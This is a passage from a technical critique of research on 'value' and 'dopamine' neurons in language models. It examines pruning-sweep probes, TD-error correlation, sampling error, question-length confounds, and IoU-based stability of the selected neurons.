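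Standardising also removes most of the differences in scale that make ranking by weight unreliable for the value probe, but averaging over tokens brings some of them back. If a standardised coordinate fluctuates independently from token to token, its average over a 100-token paragraph has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the average of a coordinate that changes slowly has a standard deviation close to 1.

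The dopamine probe has 32 hidden units, compared with 1,024 in the value probe, so it has about 115,000 first-layer weights in the 7B Qwen model. Xu and colleagues train it to minimise the squared difference between its output and $\delta_t$. They train and test it only on paragraphs with $|\delta_t| > 0.3$. They then prune the inputs as in the value-neuron sweep and compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and estimated TD errors on the validation questions.

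For the 7B and 14B Qwen models on MATH500, the curves stay mostly flat over a wide range of pruning ratios. Xu and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of neurons holds the information needed to signal reward prediction errors.

Other work makes it plausible that hidden states contain information of this kind. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, 2026) trained probes that could predict which steps of a reasoning chain matter most for the final answer, before the model had written the following steps. Activations were more informative than the text of the chain. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to study Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement learning problems given in its prompt. Sparse autoencoders are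 networks that re-express a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature usually corresponds to a direction across many coordinates rather than to a few coordinates.

### A flat curve can be low

A probe that has learned nothing also produces a flat curve, at 0 for Spearman correlation and at 0.5 for AUC. A drop therefore has to be compared with the curve's height above that chance level. If the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.59, the curve looks flat on an axis from 0 to 1, but the probe has lost a quarter of its advantage over chance.

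For the dopamine probe in the 7B model, the mean Spearman correlation over all layers and three random seeds is 0.281. Squaring this gives 0.08, so the predicted ranks account for about 8% of the variation in the true ranks. A flat curve at about this height shows only that a few coordinates preserve a weak signal.

### Leaving out the small changes

The figure of 0.281 also depends on the threshold $\tau$ below which paragraphs drop out. Xu and colleagues tried four thresholds:

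| Paragraphs kept | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| $\lvert\delta_t\rvert > 0.1$ | 0.152 |
| $\lvert\delta_t\rvert > 0.2$ | 0.267 |
| $\lvert\delta_t\rvert > 0.3$ | 0.281 |
| $\lvert\delta_t\rvert > 0.4$ | 0.193 |

They take the peak at 0.3 as support for their choice. But changing the threshold changes the test as well as the training data, so the four numbers don't measure performance on the same task.

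Removing the middle of a range raises a correlation even if the probe gets no better. Suppose TD errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a probe's predictions have an ordinary correlation of 0.20 with them. Keeping only the errors beyond ±0.3 leaves about 23% of the steps, and among those the correlation is about 0.33.

The filter also turns the task into something close to telling gains from losses. Every remaining gain is above 0.3 and every remaining loss is below −0.3, which leaves a gap of at least 0.6 between the two groups. Imagine a probe that has some ability to separate the groups, but orders the steps within each group at random. If a share $\pi$ of the steps are gains, its expected Spearman correlation is approximately

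$$\rho \approx 3\pi(1-\pi)(2A - 1),$$

where $A$ is the AUC for telling gains from losses. With equal numbers of gains and losses, a perfect separation gives 0.75. A correlation of 0.281 requires an AUC of only 0.69. The dopamine probe may well know something about the size of a change, but its overall correlation is no higher than a mediocre gain-or-loss detector could reach. Reporting the AUC for the sign, together with separate correlations among the gains and among the losses, would settle the matter.

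Even the sign may be easier to predict than it seems, because state value can't go below 0 or above 1. From a value of 0.8, the largest possible gain is 0.2, which the filter discards. Every paragraph that starts above 0.7 and survives the filter is therefore a loss, and every surviving paragraph that starts below 0.3 is a gain. A probe could get many signs right by detecting how well the answer was going before the paragraph, without detecting any change. Standardising within each answer makes this harder by removing constant differences between easy and hard questions, but the value also moves within an answer. A good check would be to test how well $-\hat V(s_{t-1})$ alone predicts the TD error on the same paragraphs.

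If the filter only made the task easier, the correlation should have kept rising at 0.4. It fell to 0.193 instead, probably because fewer paragraphs were left for training and testing, or by chance. Because 0.281 is the best of four noisy results, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

A probe trained and tested without small changes may also behave unpredictably on ordinary paragraphs, where changes are small. The lower score at a threshold of 0.1 suggests that the probe performs poorly on such paragraphs, or that the estimates of small changes are mostly noise.

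### Noise in the estimated changes

Each $\hat V(s_t)$ is the fraction of $K$ attempts that succeed, and the paper doesn't give $K$. If the true value is $V$, the estimate has variance $V(1-V)/K$, and the TD error combines the noise of two such estimates. With $V = 0.5$ and $K = 8$, the estimated TD error of a paragraph that leaves $V$ unchanged has a standard deviation of 0.25. About 21% of such paragraphs would pass the 0.3 filter and enter the data as large gains or losses. With $K = 32$, about 2% would.

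This noise lowers the correlation that any probe can reach. For ordinary correlation, when the noise is independent of the true changes,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}}.$$

If the true changes and the noise have equal variance, even a perfect probe would reach a Pearson correlation of only 0.71. Spearman correlation has a similar limit, although the filter complicates the exact figure. The dopamine probe may therefore be better than its correlation of 0.281 suggests.

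Noise also makes the curve look flatter. Under the same assumption, if pruning lowers the correlation with the true changes from 0.60 to 0.50, the correlation with the estimates falls only from 0.42 to 0.35. More completions per boundary would raise the whole curve and make any decline easier to see.

### Sampling error

The small number of validation questions, about 100 for MATH500, adds further uncertainty. The 7B model answers 75.2% of MATH500 correctly, so there would be roughly 75 successes and 25 failures. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUC $A$ is

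$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0},$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For $A = 0.7$, $n_1 = 75$ and $n_0 = 25$, the numerator is 5.87 and the denominator 1,875, so the standard error is 0.056. The 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.81, which covers anything from a poor predictor to a fairly good one. Halving the standard error would take about 400 validation questions.

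For a Spearman correlation close to zero, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.07 for 200 independent paragraphs. The true uncertainty is probably larger here because the paragraphs aren't independent. Those from one answer share a question, and neighbouring TD errors share a value estimate, so if $\hat V(s_t)$ is too high, $\delta_t$ comes out too high and $\delta_{t+1}$ too low. Averaging over layers doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every layer's score comes from the same answers.

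Xu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their curves by bootstrapping. Separately at each pruning ratio, they repeatedly resample the validation set with replacement and recompute the score, then plot the results as shaded bands around the curves. The bands show how uncertain each score is, but a claim of flatness is about the drop between two ratios, and the bands don't give the uncertainty of that drop.

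The difference between two scores has a variance of

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

where $c$ is the correlation between their sampling errors. The full and the pruned probe face the same questions, so a sample with unusually easy questions tends to help both, and $c$ is usually high. If both standard errors are 0.056 and $c = 0.9$, the difference has a standard error of 0.025. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.079. A drop of 0.06 would then look negligible, with two heavily overlapping bands, although it is more than twice its actual standard error.

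A paired bootstrap accounts for this by scoring both probes on the same random sample of questions and recording the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval for the drop. For the dopamine probe, each sample should include all the paragraphs for every question drawn, because those paragraphs are related.

An interval that includes zero still doesn't show that the curve is flat, because with few questions it may also include large drops. A researcher who wants to claim flatness should decide beforehand how large a drop would be negligible, then check whether the interval rules out anything larger. If that limit is 0.02 and 100 questions give a standard error of 0.025, then 100 questions are far too few. Even if pruning did no harm, the researcher would need more than 400 questions to have an even chance of ruling out a drop of that size.

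Sampling error also tends to inflate the highest score on a curve. To compare value neurons with other ways of predicting success, Xu and colleagues use the AUC at the optimal pruning ratio. If the true AUC were the same at all 15 ratios, and the measured scores each had a standard error of 0.056 and a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the highest of the 15 would on average exceed the true value by about 0.03. Choosing the ratio on one set of questions and measuring the AUC on another would avoid this bias.

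### Guided search

Xu and colleagues also use the dopamine probe to guide the language model while it writes. The probe serves as a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. At each paragraph boundary, the language model generates four candidates, the probe scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the next step. This repeats until the language model reaches a final answer.

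They compare the probe with three alternatives. Greedy decoding produces a single candidate by always taking the most likely token. Random selection picks one of the four candidates by chance. The implicit process reward model scores a candidate by how much more probable it is under the model trained with reinforcement learning than under the base model it came from. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

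| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 72.2 | 90.7 |
| Random | 72.2 | 90.7 |
| Implicit process reward model | 75.0 | 92.8 |
| Dopamine probe | 77.8 | 94.4 |

The MATH500 results are averages over three random seeds for the 7B Qwen model on validation questions. For GSM8K, Xu and colleagues used a probe trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, so its advantage there doesn't depend on training on similar grade-school problems.

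On MATH500, the lead is 5.6 points over random selection and 2.8 points over the best alternative. With 100 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy near 75% is 4.3 points. Repeating the search with three seeds and using the same questions for every method makes the comparison more precise than that, but the 2.8-point lead is still uncertain. The number of questions is also uncertain, because an accuracy averaged over three runs on 100 questions must be a multiple of a third of a point, and the accuracies of 72.2 and 77.8 are not.

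If the gain is real, it is useful evidence that the probe detects differences between good and bad steps. The search depends only on the order of four candidates, and Spearman correlation measures order. The search is also a harder test than the sweep in one respect, because the probe has to score every candidate, including those that barely change the chance of success.

The probe-guided search is relevant to sparsity only if most of the probe's inputs were pruned first, and the paper doesn't report that they were. A probe that reads all 3,584 coordinates could guide the search just as well if the signal were spread evenly across them. Repeating the search with the probe pruned to 36 coordinates would test the claim about dopamine neurons by showing how much of the 5.6-point gain remained.

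## Would other neurons, or a simpler cue, predict the number as well?

A flat pruning curve shows that a small set of neurons is enough to predict the number. Many other sets of the same size might do equally well, but the sweep does not test them. The curve can be flat even if every coordinate of the hidden state carries the signal equally.

### A signal spread over every coordinate

Suppose a hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, and each of them is

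$$h_i = 0.5\,s + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $s$ is the signal, with variance 1, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, also with variance 1. The noise is independent of the signal and of the noise in other coordinates. Nothing here is sparse, and a single coordinate correlates with the signal at only 0.45.

Averaging $m$ coordinates leaves the signal's contribution unchanged, with a variance of 0.25, but reduces the variance of the noise to $1/m$. The average therefore correlates with the signal at

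$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 + 1/m}}.$$

This value is 0.999 for all 3,584 coordinates and still 0.95 for 36 picked at random. A sweep would therefore lose very little by removing 99% of the inputs, and a researcher might conclude that the last 36 carry the signal, even though which 36 survived would depend on chance differences between the probe's weights.

The loss looks even smaller in AUC, because the signal itself predicts success only moderately well. Suppose successes and failures are equally common, the signal follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, and knowing it exactly would give an AUC of 0.70. The table shows what happens when the factor 0.5 is replaced by smaller values:

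| Factor | Signal's share of each coordinate's variance | Correlation, 36 coordinates | Correlation, all 3,584 | AUC, 36 coordinates | AUC, all 3,584 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.997 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.986 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With about 100 validation questions, nobody could detect a drop from 0.70 to 0.69, and even a drop to 0.65 could easily be missed.

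The example depends on a strong signal. A factor of 0.5 means that one quantity accounts for a fifth of the variance in every coordinate, which is a lot for a hidden state that also represents everything else about the text. If it accounted for only 1%, the curve would clearly fall. A flat curve is therefore evidence against a very thinly spread signal, but not against one that is moderately strong in every coordinate. The curve would be even flatter if some coordinates carried more of the signal than others, because a reasonable ranking would tend to keep those.

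The assumption of independent noise is less realistic. If the noise in any two coordinates correlates at 0.2, the average of 36 coordinates correlates with the signal at 0.73 and the average of all of them at 0.75. The curve is lower and even flatter, because averaging can't remove noise that all the coordinates share. But shared noise may affect the coordinates in a different pattern from the signal. A probe can then use some coordinates to estimate the noise and subtract it from others. This works better with more coordinates, so pruning would do more harm.

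### Three controls

Three further experiments can distinguish a concentrated signal from a spread-out one. A researcher can train new probes on random sets of 36 coordinates, train one on the 36 lowest-ranked coordinates, or remove the selected 36 and train one on everything else. In two extreme cases, the correlations with the signal would be:

| Inputs to the new probe | Only the selected 36 carry the signal | All coordinates carry it, with a factor of 0.5 |
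|---|---|---|
| Random 36 | 0 for most sets | 0.95 |
| Lowest-ranked 36 | 0 | 0.95 |
| All but the selected 36 | 0 | 0.999 |

In the concentrated case, about 69% of random sets contain none of the 36 informative coordinates, and most of the others contain just one.

A comparison with random sets is fair only if the researcher retrains the probe on each set, including the selected one. The original probe gave the selected coordinates large weights, so random coordinates could do badly with the original weights even if they were just as informative. It also takes many random sets to show that the selected one is unusual. An ordinary set would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99 random sets.

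In Fan and colleagues' tests on BERT, thirty random neurons achieved about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that the thirty best-ranked neurons did. The gap in accuracy narrowed from 0.14 with thirty neurons to 0.06 with a hundred, so comparing against random neurons is most informative for small sets. Fan and colleagues point out that different sets of neurons can learn the same concept, in which case there is no single correct set to find.

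Comparing the 36 lowest-ranked coordinates with the top 36 tests the ranking. If both sets predict success equally well, the ranking doesn't sort coordinates by how informative they are. This can happen when many coordinates duplicate each other, because the probe may give each copy only a small weight. Researchers have found correlated clusters of this kind among hallucination neurons.

Removing the selected coordinates tests whether the signal can be found elsewhere. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron, their classifier lost almost no accuracy. One can also repeat the removal, each time ranking the remaining coordinates again and deleting the new top 36. The more rounds it takes for prediction to fail, the more widely the signal is spread. In the example with a factor of 0.5, 98 rounds would leave 56 coordinates, and their average would still correlate with the signal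 at 0.97.

Xu and colleagues report none of these controls for their sweep. They compare against random neurons when they zero neurons in the running model and when they measure the overlap between selected sets, but neither comparison shows how well random neurons predict success. The sweep therefore does not show whether another 1% of the coordinates would predict success just as well.

### Good probes and poor rankings

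A retrained probe's score depends on the quality of the probe as well as on the neurons it receives. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated these two influences in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, which has 768 coordinates per layer, and compared three methods of ranking coordinates to find those that carry grammatical attributes of a word, such as tense, gender and number.

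The linear method trains a linear classifier and ranks coordinates by the average size of their weights, much as the value-neuron sweep does. The Gaussian method assumes that activations follow a bell curve for each label. It starts with the coordinate that classifies best on its own, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the classification most.

The third method, Probeless, requires no classifier. It computes the average activation $q_i(z)$ of coordinate $i$ over all words with label $z$, and gives the coordinate the score

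$$r_i = \sum_{z,z'} |q_i(z) - q_i(z')|.$$

A coordinate ranks high for tense if, for example, its average differs greatly between past and present verbs.

Antverg and Belinkov then paired each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. They trained each classifier on the top $k$ coordinates, for $k$ up to 150, and repeated this with every ranking reversed and with a random order. They tested all 14 combinations on 156 tasks, each defined by a language, an attribute and a layer.

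For any one classifier, the original order generally gave significantly better accuracy across the tasks than the random order, which was significantly better than the reversed order. All three ranking methods therefore find informative coordinates.

By contrast, in about half of the tasks, one of the two classifiers with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other with its own ranking. Anyone who judged the rankings by these scores would have preferred a random or deliberately bad ranking to a good one.

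Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate than the linear one because it memorised which words had which label. Antverg and Belinkov detected this by giving each word a random label and training the classifiers again. Random labels have no grammatical pattern to learn, so accuracy on this task reflects memorisation. They subtracted it from accuracy on the real task to get a measure called selectivity. Once the classifiers had enough neurons, the linear classifier had higher selectivity in every task. In other tasks, the Gaussian classifier did badly because few informative coordinates followed a bell curve.

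The linear classifier also did better with small sets from the Gaussian ranking than with small sets from its own. Xu and colleagues likewise find value neurons by ranking inputs by the weights of the probe that will use them, so their ranking may not identify the best small set even for that probe.

Memorisation is less of a concern for the value probe because, although words recur in different sentences, the probe is validated on questions it has not seen in training. A more relevant lesson is to vary the probe and the ranking separately. One could rank the coordinates by the difference between their averages for successes and for failures, divided by their standard deviation, and train both a linear and a two-layer probe on the top 36. If the value neurons are the best set, they should predict better than these 36 with either probe.

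The neurons that predict best may also differ from the ones the model uses most. When Antverg and Belinkov altered neurons in the running model, those chosen by the Probeless ranking usually had the strongest effect on the intended attribute in multilingual BERT, although that ranking had usually done worse than the other two in the probing tests.

### Single neurons against random neurons

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, October 2026) includes a comparison with random neurons. Kadir and colleagues gave five language models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. Each attention block in these models has many heads that work in parallel, and the researchers searched for the heads that the models need for this task. They use "neuron" to mean one entry of a head's output, not a hidden-state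 coordinate or an MLP neuron.

Within the selected heads, they zeroed one neuron at a time and picked the one whose loss most reduced the probability of the correct answer. They then trained a simple classifier on this neuron's activation to detect whether the model was retrieving an address or domain name from a record. For comparison, they trained classifiers on 20 random neurons from the same head and 20 from anywhere among the candidate heads. The AUCs were:

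| Model | Best neuron | Random, same head (average) | Random, any head (average) | Best neuron on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.654 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.744 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.724 | 0.463 |

In four of the five models, the best neuron clearly beat the average random neuron. The exception was Qwen3-8B, even though a classifier using the whole output of its one selected head reached an AUC of 1.000. Kadir and colleagues conclude that the signal in this model doesn't reduce to any one neuron. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because they chose the neuron for its effect on the answer, not its AUC, and another neuron in the same head might have predicted better.

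The random neurons are also predictive, with average AUCs of 0.63 to 0.75. Without this control, a neuron with an AUC of 0.70 might have seemed special. The random neurons' scores also vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.20. In the four successful models, the best neuron was only 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations above the random average, so some random neurons may have come close to it. The share of random neurons that matched the best one would be more informative than the average.

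Kadir and colleagues also ranked the neurons by how informative their activations are about the label, without intervening in the model. This ranking and the one based on zeroing put the same neuron first only in Qwen3.5-4B. In three models they agreed on the head but not the neuron, and in Qwen3.5-9B they disagreed on both. Since the best neuron still predicted very well in most of these models, several neurons probably carry overlapping signals.

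The last column shows how the same single-neuron classifiers did on records from a different source, without retraining. Three of them fell below an AUC of 0.5, while classifiers that used all the selected heads stayed at or above 0.971. A neuron that beats random neurons on one dataset therefore may not carry the intended signal on another.

Kadir and colleagues trained classifiers on the 20 highest-scoring heads of each model, and all of them reached an AUC of 1.000 on held-out examples. In another control, where the prompts contained the question without a record, they still labelled every prompt a retrieval, because they had learned to recognise the wording of the question. Filtering the heads for this problem solved it in the three Qwen models but in neither Gemma model.

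### Question length

The value probe could be using a simple cue as well. At $s_0$, the model has read only the question, so anything about the question that is related to difficulty could help the probe predict success. Length is an obvious candidate, and Xu and colleagues included it in their comparison of ways to predict success:

| Benchmark | Model | Value neurons | Linear probe, all coordinates | Model's stated confidence | Question length |
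|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| MATH500 | Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| ARC | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ARC | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| ARC | Gemma-3-4B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| ARC | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
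| Average | | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The value neurons have the highest average score, but question length comes second, ahead of a trained probe that uses the whole hidden state. Question length's margin above the chance level of 0.5 is about 70% of the value neurons' margin. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length scores higher than the value neurons on both benchmarks.

The value neurons' lead over question length is harder to judge because their scores are AUCs at the optimal pruning ratio, averaged over layers 2 to 4. With 100 validation questions, picking the best of 15 ratios can inflate the AUC by about 0.03 if the errors at different ratios correlate at 0.9, or by about 0.01 if they correlate at 0.99. Averaging over layers doesn't remove this bias when every layer's score has it. Question length has no setting to optimise, so its AUC doesn't have this bias.

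On MATH500, the value neurons score an average of only 0.03 higher than question length, a gap that choosing the best ratio could explain by itself. On ARC, the average gap is 0.07, with gaps of about 0.10 in three of the four models. The ARC results are therefore better evidence that the probe detects something beyond length.

Xu and colleagues describe their method as using far fewer coordinates than the linear probe, but their comparison doesn't give the pruning ratios. The best ratio may be a low one, which would keep most of the coordinates. The score would support the claim about sparsity only if it came from a ratio fixed in advance, such as 0.99. The two probes also differ in design and training, so the higher score doesn't show that a small set of neurons is better than the full hidden state. A better probe could account for the difference, as in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments.

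Good performance on a new dataset doesn't rule out a simple cue as the explanation. After training on MATH500, the value probe reached an AUC of 0.692 on GSM8K, only slightly above the 0.661 that question length reached with no training.

If the probe really predicts success better than question length does, it must be doing more than estimating length and predicting lower success for longer questions, because a noisy estimate of length would predict less well than length itself. But the additional information might come from another simple cue, such as the topic, the number of formulas or the type of answer required. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained directly on outcomes can rely on features of the question that correlate with success. TD learning doesn't prevent this at $s_0$, where the ideal prediction is still the chance of success given the question, so any cue that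 helps predict that chance is useful.

If longer questions are harder for a model, a good internal estimate of its chance of success should be lower for them, so a relationship with length isn't necessarily a flaw. But a probe could produce the same scores by combining simple facts about the question, even if the model never forms such an estimate.

One way to measure the probe's contribution is to predict success from simple cues such as length and topic, then add the probe's output as another input and see how much the AUC improves on new questions. Another is to calculate the AUC only from pairs of one success and one failure whose questions are about equally long, though this requires a larger validation set.

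A stronger test would be to add irrelevant sentences to some questions and keep the versions that don't change the model's success rate. A probe that reads state value should then give about the same prediction as before, while one that relies on length should predict a lower chance of success.

A researcher could also have the model answer the same question many times and compare the probe's predictions partway through the successful and failed attempts. The question's length, topic and wording are the same in every attempt, so they can't explain any difference between the predictions. This test would apply only to questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and the probe's predictions could still reflect simple cues in the partial answers, such as their length.

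## Do the same neurons come back with new data, seeds or models?

A pruning sweep ranks the coordinates using one probe and one set of answers. Repeating the selection under new conditions shows how much of that ranking was specific to the first run. If the value neurons are a fixed part of the model, a second probe should select most of them again.

### Intersection over union

Xu and colleagues measure the agreement between two selected sets, $A$ and $B$, by IoU, the number of coordinates they share divided by the number in either. If each set has $k$ coordinates and they share $m$, the union has $2k - m$, so

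$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{m}{2k-m}, \qquad m = \frac{2k\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}.$$

The scale can mislead, because two sets that share half their members have an IoU of 0.33, not 0.5.

Random sets also overlap a little. At pruning ratio $p$, each member of $A$ has a chance of $1-p$ of being in a randomly chosen $B$, so on average $m = (1-p)k$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

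which is 0.333 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.005 at $p = 0.99$. Xu and colleagues average over the exact distribution of $m$ and get the same values to three decimals.

### Related models

They trained value probes on MATH500 for the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and for two models that other researchers had derived from it by reinforcement learning. One of these, SimpleRL-Zoo, is the 7B model from the pruning sweeps. The other is PPO-Zero. The IoUs, averaged over layers 2 to 4, were:

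| Models compared | $p = 0.50$ | $p = 0.80$ | $p = 0.90$ | $p = 0.96$ | $p = 0.98$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.723 | 0.513 | 0.429 | 0.326 | 0.290 | 0.283 |
| Base and PPO-Zero | 0.705 | 0.525 | 0.408 | 0.316 | 0.310 | 0.290 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.676 | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.266 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Chance | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

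At $p = 0.99$, each set has 36 coordinates. An IoU of 0.283 means two sets share about 16 of them, and 0.236 means about 14. Two random sets would share 0.4 coordinates on average. The overlap is far above chance, but more than half of one model's value neurons are not value neurons in its close relative.

If each descendant had kept 16 of the base model's 36 coordinates at random, the two would share only about 7, but they share 14. Some coordinates are evidently much more likely than others to stay in the set.

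Xu and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that the base model already represented value before reinforcement learning. The overlap shows that probes for the three models favour many of the same coordinates, but it doesn't show that they do so because those coordinates represent value.

This comparison makes sense only for models that share a base. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), pairs of transformers with the same architecture and training task, but different random starting weights, computed the same function in residual streams that differed by a rotation. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the same work, describes this rotation as statistically indistinguishable from a random one, so coordinate 1,517 of one model has no counterpart in the other. The experiments covered models of up to about 70 million parameters, but the reasoning applies to larger ones. Flat pruning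 curves in Llama, Gemma and Qwen can show that all three have the same pattern, but not that the same neurons are responsible.

### Different datasets

In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues also kept the model fixed and changed the questions. They trained probes for layer 3 of the 14B Qwen model on GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva Math, ARC and the STEM part of MMLU. For every pair of datasets, the selected coordinates overlapped more than chance. The IoU for GSM8K and ARC exceeded 0.6 at $p = 0.99$, so they shared about three quarters of their coordinates. This is a strong result because GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems and ARC of science questions.

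Many of these curves also turned upward as $p$ approached 1, which suggests that a small group of coordinates is at the top of both rankings. The curves for the three 7B models don't show this. It is hard to say why, because both the model sizes and the dataset pairs differ.

For the dopamine neurons, the first version reports a significant overlap between the top 50 on MATH500 and the top 50 on Minerva Math, and both lists include coordinate 1,517 of layer 5. Its selection rule favoured coordinates with sharp spikes in both directions. A coordinate that spikes on one set of mathematics problems will probably spike on another, whether or not the spikes track progress.

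### Why uniform chance is a weak baseline

The chance value of 0.005 assumes that a meaningless ranking is equally likely to pick any coordinate, but a ranking by probe weights might favour some coordinates for reasons unrelated to value, such as their scale. If two rankings each picked 36 coordinates at random from the same 80 favoured ones, they would share about 16, which is the overlap between the base model and its descendants. A pool of 80 is plausible, because roughly 2% to 5% of coordinates reached extreme values in the small models that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, and 80 is about 2% of 3,584.

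The best evidence against this explanation comes from a probe that Xu and colleagues trained to predict the next token, as a control for their ablation experiments. The neurons it selected overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, compared with 0.5% by chance. The overlap should have been much larger if every probe drew on the same conspicuous coordinates, so the ranking depends on what the probe is trained to predict.

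However, predicting a token is a very different task from predicting one number, so a probe may distribute its weights differently. A closer control would train the same value probe on shuffled outcomes, with each answer given the outcome of another. If probes trained this way selected many of the same coordinates as the real one, the overlap between models or datasets would be weak evidence that those coordinates carry value.

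The probes may also agree because they started with the same weights. Xu and colleagues list a single random seed, 0, for training. A seed usually fixes a probe's starting weights, so two probes with the same seed and input size would rank all coordinates identically before training. Coordinates whose weights barely change during training would keep their original order. This would inflate the IoU mostly at low pruning ratios, because the highest-ranked coordinates are probably those whose weights have changed most. Giving each probe its own seed would remove the problem.

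The three 7B models answered the same MATH500 questions. A coordinate that happens to be high on the easy questions in a training set of 400 could look useful in all three, because their hidden states are similar. Training each model's probe on different questions would show how much of the overlap remains.

### Which repetitions have been tried

"Stable" can refer to several kinds of repetition, and Xu and colleagues report overlaps for only two:

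| What changes | Overlap of value neurons at $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Above 0.6 for GSM8K and ARC |
| Model, with the same base | 0.236 to 0.290 |
| Random seed of the probe | Not reported |
| Sample of training questions | Not reported |
| Sampled responses to the same questions | Not reported |

Without a comparison between seeds, the overlap of 0.283 between two models is hard to interpret. If two probes trained on the same model with different seeds overlapped at 0.9, then 0.283 would mean that reinforcement learning had changed the set of neurons considerably, but if they overlapped at only 0.3, then 0.283 would be about as high as it could be. Xu and colleagues used three seeds when they compared thresholds for the dopamine probe, but they averaged the correlations and did not compare sets of neurons.

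Random sampling of the responses also adds variation. Each model answered every question only once, so a question that it solves half the time was marked 1 or 0 by chance. A second round of answers would change 37% of the 7B model's marks if it had the same 75.2% chance of success on every question, and none if it always solved some questions and never solved the others. The actual share is somewhere between these two figures. Xu and colleagues list stability across sampled responses as a possible confound and leave it for future work.

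In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) selected MLP neurons that predict whether a model will give a false answer. For each of three datasets, they drew five random samples with replacement from the training questions and repeated the selection on each. The average IoU between the resulting sets was 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45. They suggest 0.7 as the minimum for a stable set, but call this an empirical guideline. An IoU of 0.47 means that about 64% of the neurons recur when only the sample changes.

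Correlated neurons are a likely reason the selection changes. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron outside the set. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, a small change in the data can change which of them the probe uses.

### Other measures of agreement

IoU depends on where the researcher cuts the ranking. Spearman correlation avoids the cut by comparing the importance scores of all coordinates, but it gives the top of the ranking very little influence. If two rankings of 3,584 coordinates are identical except that the first 36 have swapped places with the next 36, their Spearman correlation is 0.99999, but their IoU at $p = 0.99$ is zero. Two rankings with the same top 36 in the same order and independent random orders below them have an IoU of 1 but a Spearman correlation of about 0.03.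 The correlation over the whole ranking therefore can't replace an overlap measure when the claim is about 1% of the coordinates.

If the importance scores for the base model and SimpleRL-Zoo, suitably rescaled, follow a joint normal distribution, the IoU of 0.723 at $p = 0.5$ implies a Spearman correlation of about 0.86. The same distribution predicts an IoU of about 0.48 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.33 at $p = 0.99$, slightly above the measured values of 0.429 and 0.283. The overlap in the top 1% is thus no greater than the general similarity between the rankings would produce, so these figures give no evidence of a separate group of value neurons.

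IoU is also awkward to compare across pruning ratios, because its chance level changes. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index that corrects the size of the intersection for chance. For two sets of size $k$ out of $N$ it is

$$I = \frac{m - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N},$$

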